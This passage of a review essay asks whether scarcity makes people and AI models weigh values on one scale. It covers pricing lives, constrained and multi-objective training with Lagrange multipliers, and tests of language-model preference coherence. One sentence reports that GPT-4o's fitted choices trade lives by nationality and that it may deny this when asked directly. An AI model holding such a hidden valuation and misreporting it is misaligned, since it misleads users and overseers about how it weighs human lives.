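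A replication by the team behind the beer studies also weakens the case for mental strain. In *An exercise in self-replication*, Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir repeated five of their 2012 experiments, most with about 1,000 people or more. They had originally found that players with few guesses in a word game did worse on a later test of mental control. This time those players did slightly better, perhaps because players with many guesses had done more work in the game. Nine of the 13 original findings held up, including the finding that scarcity makes people concentrate. In a shooting game, players with few shots took longer over the first one in each level than players with many, and they scored more points per shot when nobody could borrow (2.4 against 1.9).

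When the same players could borrow shots at high interest, they borrowed 20% of their budget on average, compared with 3% among players with many shots, and they scored lower than similar players who could not borrow. Scarcity improved how they used their current shots but made them worse at weighing those shots against later ones. An agent with a common currency would have to do both well.

### What a steadier valuation measures

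In the beer experiments, each person named one price for one beer. The average offers for the resort and the shop were similar, which shows that the location had little effect on the group. It doesn't show that any individual would have named the same price twice, because a group can be more consistent than its members, as with Becker's random shoppers.

Someone who would pay exactly $5.50 for a beer anywhere has a steady price for beer, but they may have no rate at which they would trade friendship for money, or health for learning. Beer, tablets and washing powder have market prices, and people buy them all the time. Scarcity might steady people's valuations of such goods without steadying values that people rarely or never exchange.

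The Zambian study comes closer to the earlier question about gaps in preference. A farmer who keeps whichever packet she receives behaves like Wentworth's pizza committee, whose members veto any swap between mushroom and pepperoni. Suppose some farmers always kept the packet they received, and the rest always went home with their favourite. The swap rate of about 30% after the 2014 harvest would then imply that 40% of farmers always kept their packet, while a rate of 40% in the hungry season would imply that only 20% did. On this interpretation, which is not the researchers' own, scarcity halved the share of farmers with a preference gap.

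Farmers might also keep their packets because they are indifferent and don't bother to swap. But when farmers received either washing powder or cash, those given the powder said it was worth almost 50% more than those given the cash did, which indifference can't easily explain. A gap in preference would produce such a range of prices at which people neither buy nor sell, and so would loss aversion, in which losing something hurts more than gaining it pleases. A loss-averse farmer may still score everything on a single scale, as long as the scores depend on what she already owns.

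A farmer might also have a complete ranking but not consult it when little is at stake. This seems the best explanation, since raising the value of the items had about the same effect as the hungry season. Farmers who already had more of their item at home were also more likely to swap it, so they did consider what another packet was worth to them. If this is right, scarcity led farmers to use preferences they already had rather than creating those preferences. The lamp result doesn't settle the matter, though, because a farmer who can't rank powder against salt might still see a clear difference between a lamp and $14.

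### Trades that people find taboo

People react very differently to a trade when one side of it is a child's life. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that nobody may weigh it against ordinary goods. They call a choice between a sacred value and money a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two sacred values a tragic trade-off.

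Robert, the hospital administrator, comes from their second experiment, in which 228 people each read one of eight versions of his story. In the taboo versions, Robert could pay $1 million for five-year-old Johnny's liver transplant or spend the money on other needs, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic versions, he had one liver and could save either Johnny or an equally sick six-year-old. The versions also varied in whether Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it very difficult and thought for a long time, and in whether he saved Johnny or chose the alternative. Participants rated the decision and their feelings about it, and the researchers combined these ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

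| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny over money | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Money over Johnny | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| One boy over the other | 4.4 | 3.2 |

When Robert chose Johnny's transplant over the money, readers were more than twice as outraged if he had thought about it for a long time, but when he chose between two boys, thinking for a long time made them less outraged. They most wanted to punish Robert, for instance by dismissing him, when he thought for a long time and then kept the money for the hospital. Those who had read about a taboo trade-off were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign. The researchers suggest that merely thinking about such a trade-off makes people feel tainted, though they concede that the story may just have convinced readers that hospitals needed help.

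These people objected to comparing the options but had no trouble ranking them. The choice between Johnny and the money seemed so obvious to them that almost any deliberation was too much. This resembles Chang's view that friendship is emphatically better than money. It doesn't support the idea that a life and $1 million can't be ranked, but it does count against the idea that people already have an exchange rate between the two.

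The wording of the story also matters. Equipment and good doctors save lives, but the taboo versions didn't mention any patients who would benefit from them. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as a routine or tragic one. People might have been less angry at Robert if the story had mentioned the patients whom the $1 million would save. Those who accept a trade-off after it is redescribed may have seen what is at stake, or the new description may only have distracted them from the money.

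What counts as taboo depends on politics too. In the first experiment, members of student political groups judged trades such as buying votes, organs or the right to adopt a child. Conservatives, liberals and socialists were outraged, but the libertarians, of whom there were only 12, hardly minded. Socialists also objected to ordinary purchases more than the others did.

Neither experiment varied how scarce money was, so they can't show whether a tighter budget would weaken the taboo. Both also measured what people say about other people's decisions, and Tetlock and colleagues note that people's actual choices may contradict a community's claim that some value has infinite weight.

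### Hiding the price

Officials with limited budgets have to make these trades whatever the public thinks of them. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock (1997) describe how officials avoid blame by delaying the decision, passing it to somebody else, or describing it so vaguely that nobody can see what they gave up. Fiske and Tetlock expect that reasoning honestly and openly about the trade-off is the worst political strategy.

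If they are right, scarcity forces an organisation to make more trades between lives and money, but it also creates more occasions on which putting an explicit price on a life could get an official dismissed. Officials may therefore prefer not to know the rate at which they trade one for the other.

Fiske and Tetlock trace the taboo to the different ways people organise their relationships. In a market, people compare things by ratios, so they can say that one thing is worth three of another. Under a system of authority, they only rank things, and in a close community they share without counting. People make trade-offs within each of these systems fairly easily, but they have no higher system for trading between them. Putting a price on a friendship therefore means applying market rules to something that belongs to another system. This theory is about what people accept, and it doesn't settle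 whether the values themselves have a common measure.

The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt applied a similar idea to whole societies in *Tragic Choices*. Most of their examples came from medical technology, as Kirkus Reviews (1978) noted. A society has to decide how much of a scarce treatment to provide, and then who will get it. The first decision means that some people who could have lived will die, but nobody yet knows who. Calabresi and Bobbitt argued that if a society's institutions depend on the idea that life is priceless, openly refusing to save someone is harmful in itself. That gives the society a reason to choose methods that hide the value it places on a life.

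Calabresi later gave accident law as an example. When courts decide who must pay for injuries, they affect how much companies spend on safety, and so how many people get hurt. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, he says this amounts "to some extent" to "pricing lives and safety", without the "heavy moral costs" of doing so directly. He thinks people tolerate such an expensive legal system partly because it avoids those moral costs.

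An economist could count the offence people take at open prices as a harm when valuing a policy. This harm depends on whether people can see the calculation, so two policies that save the same lives for the same money could differ in value only because one came with a published price. A society could have a common currency that includes this harm and still have a good reason not to announce it.

Some governments do publish a price. US agencies use a figure called the value of a statistical life to weigh the benefits of major safety rules against their costs. *Efficient Ethical Principles for Making Fatal Choices* (2021) bases this figure on people's attitudes to small changes in risk. But publishing a price doesn't guarantee that everyone uses the same one. Vaupel (1981) reviewed 24 policy analyses that put a dollar value on a life, and the single figures they used ranged from $55,000 to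 $7 million.

### What a year of life costs

The prices implied by actual spending vary far more. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. Some saved more than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. The median was $19,000 per year of life for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

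That list includes measures that nobody had adopted, so by itself it doesn't show what the country paid. A follow-up by Tengs for the National Center for Policy Analysis accounted for how widely each measure was used. It covered 185 measures, which together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective of them would have saved 1,230,000 years.

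Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, but only 80% of them were screened. Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, about 23,000 times as much, and were fully implemented. Moving $45,000 a year from the plants to the screening would have paid to screen the remaining newborns and saved 192 more years of life annually.

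Some measures have benefits besides the years of life they save. Seat belts also prevent nonfatal injuries, and limits on pollution protect wildlife. People may also think that a company has a special duty not to poison its workers. Values like these could justify some of the differences, just as a concern for innovation could justify the high prices the NHS pays for new medicines. But these values would have to be very large to justify a ratio of 23,000. Tengs also found no relationship between how cost-effective 139 proposed government regulations were and whether the government adopted them.

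Money was scarce throughout, yet the rates stayed far apart. Many agencies, insurers and companies made these decisions, and most of them could not have spent their money on another's programme. The two hospital departments that valued young and old lives at different rates were in the same position. A limited total budget pushes the rates towards a single one only if somebody can move money between all the programmes and has a reason to compare the rates.

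## Training AI systems with limited capacity or required minimums

One training process covers all of an AI model's goals, so its developers, unlike the separate agencies, can apply one exchange rate everywhere. They usually score each goal and adjust the model's parameters to raise a weighted sum of the scores. Whether the trained model behaves as if it were maximizing that sum depends partly on what limited the training.

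Researchers call training "constrained" in two different situations. A model may have too few parameters to do every task well, or its developers may require it to meet a set standard on one measure, such as keeping harmful answers below 1%. In the example of the clinic-and-library foundation, a shortage of parameters is like the $80,000 budget. A required standard is like a rule that the clinic must treat at least 500 patients, which the trustees could adopt whatever their budget.

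### Tasks that share a layer

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian et al., 2023) studies a simple network that predicts k different quantities from the same inputs. A shared layer condenses the inputs into q numbers. Each task has its own "head", which predicts one quantity as a weighted sum of those q numbers, using its own weights. The width of the layer, q, is the capacity that the tasks share.

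A task's ideal prediction is the best it could make if no other task used the layer. Suppose none of the k ideal predictions is a weighted combination of the others. If q is at least k, the layer can represent all of them, so every task reaches its lowest possible error, whatever positive weights the tasks are given. If q is smaller than k, each task can reproduce only part of its ideal prediction, and the tasks compete over what the layer computes.

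To see the effect of this competition, suppose three tasks have ideal predictions that vary by the same amount, with a correlation of −0.2 between each pair. A task's score is the share of the variation in its ideal prediction that the model reproduces.

| Width of the shared layer | Best result that treats the tasks equally | Weights that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% on each task | none |
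| 2 | 80% on each task | equal weights |
| 3 | 100% on each task | any positive weights |

With a width of 1, the model can also score 80% on any one of the three tasks and 20% on each of the other two. The three possible lopsided models average 40% on each task. Therefore, for any weights, at least one of them has a higher weighted sum than the balanced model, although none is a Pareto improvement on it.

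For a width of 1, Hu and colleagues prove that weighted sums can reach the whole trade-off frontier if the signs of the ideal predictions can be chosen so that no two are negatively correlated. A quantity is no harder to predict than its negative, because a head can multiply by a negative number. In the example, reversing one task makes two of the correlations positive but leaves the third negative, and further reversals always leave at least one pair negatively correlated. With two tasks, the condition always holds.

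For a width of k − 1, the same condition applies instead to the inverse of the matrix of overlaps between the ideal predictions. The example meets this condition, so a layer of width 2 is enough to make the balanced result achievable.

Both conditions are sufficient. They are also necessary under two technical assumptions about the shape of the frontier, which aren't needed with only three tasks. If the ideal predictions point in random directions, the chance of meeting the condition for a width of 1 falls exponentially as the number of tasks grows. Hu and colleagues expect similar results for widths between 1 and k − 1 but haven't proved them. Their proofs cover only linear networks whose tasks share the same inputs.

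They tested the theory on data from a robot, where each task was to predict a torque (a turning force) from positions, velocities and accelerations. They chose three torques that fail the condition and a layer of width 1, then trained 100,000 models with random weights. Nearly all the results favoured one or two tasks, and a large area in the middle of the frontier stayed empty. Two versions of a method called MGDA produced results in that area. At each step, MGDA looks for a change that improves every task at once, and it stops when it finds none.

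Their remedy for weighted sums is to train several networks and pick one at random for each prediction. In the three-task example, picking among the lopsided models beats the balanced model on average, but each result is still lopsided, as with the earlier coin tosses. It also requires storing three models instead of one, which is awkward when capacity is already scarce.

The balanced model still maximizes a single score, its score on its worst task, like an agent that picks (4, 4) over (10, 0) and (0, 10). Developers who want a small model to be balanced could therefore train it to maximize that score.

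### Larger models and separate models

In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) trained image models of various sizes on pairs of tasks or pairs of image collections, varying the weights from all on one to all on the other. The best weights were rarely equal, but the ranking of the weights by performance changed little with model size, so a shortage of capacity did not appear to determine the right exchange rate. They suggest that developers could search for good weights on a small model and use them as a starting point for a large one.

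When researchers trained networks on six styles of image at once, tuned weights beat equal weights by 1.2 percentage points in a narrow network and by 0.4 points in one four times as wide. This fits the idea that weights matter less when capacity is plentiful, but it compares only two widths, and even the wider network was far from performing perfectly on every style. The results are not evidence of a constant exchange rate, because the researchers ranked the weights by the same standard, average performance, at every size.

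Royer and colleagues also compared each joint model with separate models of the same size, each trained on one task or collection. Joint models improved relative to separate ones as size increased. For photographs and sketches, the joint model was worse than the separate models when small and better when large. What a model learned from one collection sometimes helped with the other, so joint training could do more than divide up capacity. On another dataset, several joint models estimated depth better than the separate model did, but none was better at dividing an image into objects. Each joint model had about half as many parameters as the two separate models combined, so a developer short of memory might still prefer a joint model.

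Language models can show an apparent trade-off between goals that has little to do with their size. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, rewarding accuracy, clarity and brevity equally. It ended at 36% accuracy, while the same model trained for accuracy alone reached 54%. Most of the loss came from combining the goals, since accuracy fell 14 points from its peak under joint training but only six under training for accuracy alone.

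One study tested nine ways of combining the goals on several models. By the study's definition, one goal suffered while another improved in 19 of 30 training runs on the mathematics problems, and accuracy was always the goal that suffered. Eighteen of those 19 runs used two models from the Qwen2.5 family. In the newer Qwen3 family, a model of similar size improved on all three goals under most methods. A Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters still lost accuracy, so more capacity did not remove the conflict.

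Lu and Jiang explain part of this with a rule about small training steps. A step that raises the combined score also raises the score for a particular goal if the model's current answers with higher combined scores tend to do better on that goal. For example, if a model gives only two kinds of answer, careful ones might score 0.8 for accuracy and 0.3 for brevity, and terse ones 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the terse answers total 1.4 and the careful ones 1.1, so training makes terse answers more common and accuracy falls. A short and accurate answer might score higher than both, but training can't reinforce it if the model never gives it.

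In that case the model ends up below the trade-off frontier, so the accuracy it gave up for brevity doesn't show how much it had to give up. The rule doesn't explain every decline. A model trained to summarize news articles, for example, shortened its summaries from 44 tokens (words or parts of words) to about four and lost most of their content, although the rule gave almost no warning.

One method raises a goal's weight when the goal's link with the combined score becomes too weak. At the method's strongest setting, the weight on accuracy rose from a third of the total to 74%, final accuracy rose from 36% to 44%, and the score for brevity fell from 0.96 to 0.86. The weights therefore changed during training to get a better result, without anyone deciding that accuracy had become more valuable.

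### When data is scarce

A good compromise between tasks can require a larger model than any single task does, and larger models usually need more data. In *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*, Wegel, So and colleagues (2025) worked out when this extra data is unavoidable.

Suppose one model has to predict recovery times at two hospitals without knowing which hospital a patient is in. The model minimizes squared error, and the two hospitals have equal weight. For a certain kind of patient, the best prediction is ten days at the first hospital and two at the second. The best compromise depends on where such patients are more common. It is eight days if they are three times as common at the first hospital and four days if they are three times as common at the second, even though the hospitals' weights are equal in both cases. Each hospital's own pattern might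 be simple, but the compromise also depends on the mix of patients, which might be complex.

Researchers can learn that mix by counting patients, without knowing how long anyone took to recover. Wegel and colleagues prove that for squared error and some similar measures, the number of labelled examples needed (here, patients with known recovery times) depends only on how complex the separate tasks are. The extra data needed for the larger model can be unlabelled. Their method first learns each task separately, then uses those results to label more data for training the joint model.

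Unlabelled data doesn't help in the same way when answers are scored only as right or wrong. A good compromise between tasks depends on how much likelier one answer is than another, not just on which is likelier. Even for someone who already knows the best model for each task, halving the permitted error requires about four times as many labelled examples. So when labelled data is scarce, developers may get a worse compromise than the model's capacity allows, whatever weights they give the tasks.

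### How a minimum becomes a price

When developers set a required level, they don't have to say how much one goal is worth in terms of another. Suppose they want the most helpful answers possible with no more than 5% of them harmful. A standard method subtracts a penalty from the score:

helpfulness − λ × (share of harmful answers − 5%).

The number λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between improving the model at the current λ and adjusting λ. If 9% of answers are harmful and the limit is 5%, λ rises in proportion to the four-percentage-point excess, so harmful answers are penalized more. If 3% are harmful, λ falls, but never below zero. When the process settles, λ is the shadow price of the requirement, which is the rate at which helpfulness would increase if the limit were loosened slightly.

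The earlier example split a budget between two values, v₁ = 12x − x² and v₂ = 8y − y². It illustrates this price if the agent instead maximizes v₁ alone, subject to a minimum for v₂.

| Budget | Minimum for v₂ | Spending (x, y) | v₁ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | (5, 1) | 35 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 12 | (4, 2) | 32 | 1 |
| 6 | 15 | (3, 3) | 27 | 3 |
| 7 | 12 | (5, 2) | 35 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 12 | (6, 2) | 36 | 0 |

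With a budget of 6 and a minimum of 12, the agent acts as if the two values had equal weight. If it kept those weights when its budget rose to 7, it would spend 4.5 and 2.5, but the agent with the minimum spends 5 and 2. The minimum is the same in the last two rows, but the multiplier halves and then falls to zero. Someone who used the multiplier to measure how much the developers care about v₂ would conclude that they cared less as money became less scarce.

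Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) point out in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* that training with a fixed penalty is the special case in which the multiplier stays constant. They compared fixed and adjustable penalties in three simulated robots whose sensor readings an attacker could alter. With one type of penalty, letting the multiplier adjust raised the worst result under attack from 3,796 to 4,802 points for one robot and from 401 to 3,866 for another. The third robot's worst result fell slightly, from 1,129 to 1,074. Tolerating a smaller loss of performance didn't always help either. With another type of penalty, the first robot scored 4,680 under one attack when the developers tolerated a 20% loss, but only 888 when they tolerated 10%.

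### A task that no fixed prices solve

Even the right weights on an agent's requirements don't always determine what it should do. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂. From either of those, it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time at R₁, at least a third at R₂, and as much of the rest as possible at R₀. The agent can do this by tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between its two options, because it then spends a third of its time in each place.

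Suppose the developers replace the two requirements with rewards, so that the agent receives 1 for each step at R₀, λ₁ for each step at R₁ and λ₂ for each step at R₂.

- If both prices are below 1, the agent returns to R₀ as often as it can, which is every second step. That leaves half its time for two places that need two-thirds.
- If λ₁ is above 1 and higher than λ₂, the agent stays at R₁ forever. If λ₂ is above 1 and higher than λ₁, it stays at R₂.
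- If both prices are exactly 1, the agent earns the same whatever it does. Tossing a coin is then one of the best policies, but so is every other policy.

No other combination works either. When three tasks shared a layer of width 1, the balanced result didn't maximize any weighted sum. Here, an observer could describe the coin-tossing agent as maximizing a weighted sum with weights of 1 and 1, but the agent couldn't work out from those weights that it should toss a coin.

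Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by including the multipliers in what the agent observes. During training, the agent learns what to do at many different multiplier values. The multipliers keep changing when the agent is in use. In one run, the agent updates them every ten steps. Ten steps away from R₁ raise λ₁ by about 0.17, and ten steps at R₁ lower it by about 0.33. So λ₁ stays level in the long run only if the agent spends a third of its time at R₁. When λ₁ climbs high enough, the agent goes to R₁ and stays until λ₁ drops below 1.

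The agent meets the requirements on average over time, even though none of the policies it follows along the way would meet them by itself. An agent trained this way will provably meet all its requirements in the long run, as long as some policy can meet them with room to spare. It will also come close to the best possible result on its main goal. In a larger simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it did so in all 100 runs.

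A more common method adjusts the policy and the multipliers together during training, then keeps the last policy. In the three-place example, that policy is wrong no matter when training stops. Training also has to readjust the policy each time the multipliers cross, which took about 8,000 rounds in one run.

The agent that sees its multipliers uses a single scale at every moment, but its exchange rate depends on what it has recently neglected, much as how much an animal values water depends on how thirsty it is. No fixed rate would explain why the agent stayed at R₁ and later at R₂. To explain both choices with one scoring rule, an observer would also have to track how far the agent had fallen behind in each place.

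### Required minimums in language models

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which scores helpfulness as a reward and harmfulness as a separate cost, and maximizes the reward while keeping the cost within a limit. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same objective in a test on a very small language model. Each answer has a reward r and a cost c, and each update raises r − ξc, where ξ is the current multiplier. The method also caps ξ. If ξ reaches its cap, the limit on cost is no longer absolute, because enough helpfulness can outweigh any further harm.

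*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines fixed weights on optional goals with multipliers on required ones. The result is still a single sum at every step of training.

Stated weights can also differ from the weights that training applies. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) examines GRPO, a popular method that generates a group of answers to the same question and scores each relative to the group's average and spread. Suppose two scores have equal weights, but one varies four times as much as the other within the group. If developers add the scores before adjusting for the spread of the total, the more variable score counts four times as much. Raising the weight on one score also changes how much every other score counts. Girgis and colleagues therefore adjust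 each score for its own spread before adding the scores together.

The experiments used school mathematics problems. The main goal was to keep answers short while meeting required levels for correctness and two kinds of formatting. The experiments compared the method with GDPO, which also adjusts each score separately but has no adjustable multipliers.

| Model size (parameters) | GDPO | Multipliers, scores added first | Multipliers, scores adjusted first |
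|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 63% correct | 64% | 71% |
| 3 billion | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| 7 billion | 77% | 73% | 89% |

Multipliers beat GDPO at every model size only when the researchers adjusted the scores first. PPO-Lagrangian, a different training method with multipliers, also reached 89% with the largest model but did worse than GDPO with the two smaller ones. With the largest model, the adjusted version was correct more often than GDPO, but its answers were about twice as long, averaging 257 tokens instead of 127. A larger fixed weight on correctness might have produced a similar tradeoff, but setting a required level spares developers from finding that weight by trial and error.

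In a driving simulation, Girgis and colleagues trained a model that handles images and text, requiring 99% compliance with three rules, such as staying on the drivable area. On recorded scenes, this training raised the overall score from 0.65 to 0.77. The best of four weighted-sum versions scored 0.62, but the four used only two sets of weights between them. The constrained model didn't reach its targets, staying on the drivable area in 93% of scenes, compared with 77% for the best weighted-sum version. It also made less progress along the route.

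Training directly on the overall score also worked badly, ending at 0.61. That score is zero whenever the car breaks a rule, so it gives the model little information about how to improve. The best formula for training therefore differed from the score the researchers wanted to raise, which is a good reason not to treat a training formula as a statement of what anyone values.

One of Lu and Jiang's nine methods was Lagrangian. In a single run on the smaller Qwen2.5 model, it ended at 44% accuracy, while a fixed weighted sum averaged 36% over several runs. Its answers were also much longer. Overall, these results suggest that multipliers often maintain a score that a poorly chosen fixed weight would let drop, but do somewhat worse on the other goals. They don't show that multipliers beat the best fixed weights, because nobody searched for those thoroughly.

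Developers can also apply a requirement after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged, estimates one multiplier from a small set of examples, and uses it to combine a reward and a cost into a new score. The method works best when the model writes several answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. It converts a limit on harm into a fixed exchange rate between harm and helpfulness, and that rate depends on the examples used to estimate it.

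Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that weighted sums are dangerous because a high score on one value can hide a critical violation of another. They want firm limits and strict priorities where the stakes are high. Multipliers only partly answer this objection, because the requirement usually applies to an average over many answers. A model could meet a 1% limit on harmful answers and still do serious damage with one answer in a hundred. To rule that out, developers would need a limit on each answer, or a measure of harm that rises steeply with the severity of the damage.

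### Following the stated weights

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour follows weights that a user chooses. The prompt gave the weights, for example 0.7 for humour and 0.3 for helpfulness. Training raised the weighted sum of the model's scores and also pushed its score on each goal towards that goal's weight. The paper compared this single model with ordinary weighted-sum training, which needed a separate model for each set of weights.

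Both approaches ranked the outcomes in the order the weights implied, with a rank correlation of 1.00, so weighted-sum training did respond to the weights, at least in direction. The single model covered a wider range of good outcomes, but the researchers tried 11 sets of weights with it and only five with weighted sums, which favours the single model on this measure. In a toy task where an agent could fish or gather wood, they trained nine agents on different weighted sums, and one activity tended to crowd out the other.

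If a model becomes funnier each time the weight on humour rises, that is weaker evidence of a common currency than a consistent exchange rate between humour and helpfulness would be. The model could still give up very different amounts of helpfulness for each extra bit of humour.

Only three of these studies address whether behaviour is scalarized. Hu and colleagues test whether weighted sums can produce every outcome on the frontier, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues test whether fixed weights can guide an agent to the best policy, and He and colleagues test whether outcomes follow the order of the weights. The other experiments measure performance, such as accuracy, compliance with rules or resistance to attack, and Wegel and colleagues calculate how much data a good compromise requires. None of the studies directly tests whether scarcity creates a common currency, which would require training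 models of several sizes on the same goals, giving them all the same set of choices with varying trade-off rates between goals, and checking whether the smaller models' choices satisfy GARP more often.

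## Whether language models trade off values at consistent rates

Whatever formula was used to train a language model, researchers can ask it to choose between outcomes or divide a budget, then check whether its answers fit a single scale. Most of these studies test whether the answers are consistent, but few make anything scarce.

### Choices between 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the outcomes in both orders and recorded how often the model preferred each one.

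They then gave every outcome a score that varies randomly around an average. If outcome x has an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), the probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If x averages one point more than y and each score has a variance of 0.5, for instance, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The scores are informative if those fitted to some choices also predict others.

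The scores predicted the choices of more capable models better. The largest models' preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for coin tosses. When asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent values emerge with scale. However, they mostly ordered the models by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and higher-scoring models differ from lower-scoring ones in training as well as size. The weaker models were less consistent, which still counts somewhat against the idea that limited capacity pushes models towards a common currency. But weaker models may also misunderstand more questions, which could hide such an effect.

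The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict each outcome's score from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes' predictions explained choices almost as well as the fitted scores did. This is better evidence than choices alone that a model computes with one scale. But as with brain recordings, the activity could track value without determining the choice.

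Forced answers also make it hard to detect when a model can't rank two outcomes. It may choose each about half the time, but so may a model that is indifferent between them. A model that always answers "A" will also appear to choose each outcome half the time once researchers average over both orders. Some models do answer by position. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave 30 models choices between sooner and later rewards. When the question set a time horizon of one to five years, models from several families changed their answer more than half the time when the options were swapped.

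### Exchange rates that depend on the amount

To estimate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues had models compare different amounts of various goods, such as numbers of lives in different countries. They fitted the scores for each good to the curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the amount. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference when asked directly.

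The curve allows the rate to change with the amounts. Suppose a is 1 for good X and 2 for good Y, and b is zero for both. Then 2 units of Y score the same as 4 of X, but 10 units of Y score the same as 100 of X. The ratio stays constant only if a is the same for both goods. Each option in the questions also contained only one good, so the questions don't show how much X the model would give up for a little more Y when it already has both.

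GPT-4o also did not trade money now for money later at a constant rate. Its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which each further month of delay matters less than the one before. Suppose a model divides an amount of money by 1 + 0.1n for a wait of n months. It will prefer $1,000 now to $1,150 in two months, but $1,150 in twelve months to $1,000 in ten. The analysis excluded models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve.

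### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

A score that fits a fixed list of outcomes might not fit slightly different outcomes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by turning statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list into ladders with seven rungs, with the original statement in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. An AI model wrote the versions by changing the quality or severity of one feature, not the number of items. For example, a ladder could run from a poor generator to an excellent one. After people and another AI model checked the ladders, 100 remained.

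The researchers compared every rung with the same 30 other statements, asking each question 20 times, 10 with each option first. A model with consistent preferences should choose a better rung over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse one. This gave 3,000 curves per model, one for each pairing of the 100 ladders with the 30 statements, showing how often the model chose each rung over the statement. A curve passed only if it never fell from one rung to the next better one.

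Ajayi and colleagues tested several models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, a model writes out its thinking before it answers. The last two columns below give the share of curves with a statistically clear trend along the ladder.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Clear trend, off | Clear trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
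| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the larger GPT-5.4. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that smaller models may become more consistent when developers train them to imitate larger ones, but they didn't test this. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, but GLM-4.5-Hybrid did worse with it.

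In all six models, reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a clear trend, and a flat curve passes the test. A model that chose the comparison statement every time, even over the best rung, would have a flat curve without contradicting itself. But a model that always answered "A" would also pass, with a flat curve at 50%. So part of the improvement with reasoning may come from models responding less to the changes between rungs, rather than weighing those changes more consistently.

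The test is also very strict. Suppose a model's true chance of choosing a rung rises evenly from 10% at the bottom to 90% at the top. With 20 independent answers per rung, chance alone would produce a dip more than half the time. Chance probably matters less here, because Ajayi and colleagues report that models usually gave nearly the same answer every time. The models also recognised which rungs were better, choosing the better one about 97% of the time on average when they compared two rungs of the same ladder directly.

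### Why the two methods disagree

A model can fail the ladder test without having a preference cycle. If it chooses rung four over a statement 90% of the time and rung five 80% of the time, its curve dips, but it still prefers both rungs to the statement. The two studies also differ in how far apart their options are in value. Three random outcomes from a varied list are often far apart, so even a rough ranking will produce few cycles. Neighbouring rungs are close together, so small inconsistencies are much more likely to show.

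A fitted score also depends on the outcomes used to fit it. Mazeika and colleagues tested their scores on new pairs from the same list of outcomes, whereas the ladders introduced new versions of those outcomes. Both findings could therefore be right if models have a fairly stable ranking of very different outcomes but respond unevenly to small changes in them.

Consistency may also vary between values. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on the four ladders about life and species, but only 39% of the time on the three about personal freedom. This comparison is weak because it involves so few ladders.

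Each ladder varies a single feature, so a pass shows that a model never rates an option lower for having more of a good thing. It doesn't show the exchange rate, which is how much of another value the model would give up to get more of that thing. Ajayi and colleagues leave tests with several competing features to future work.

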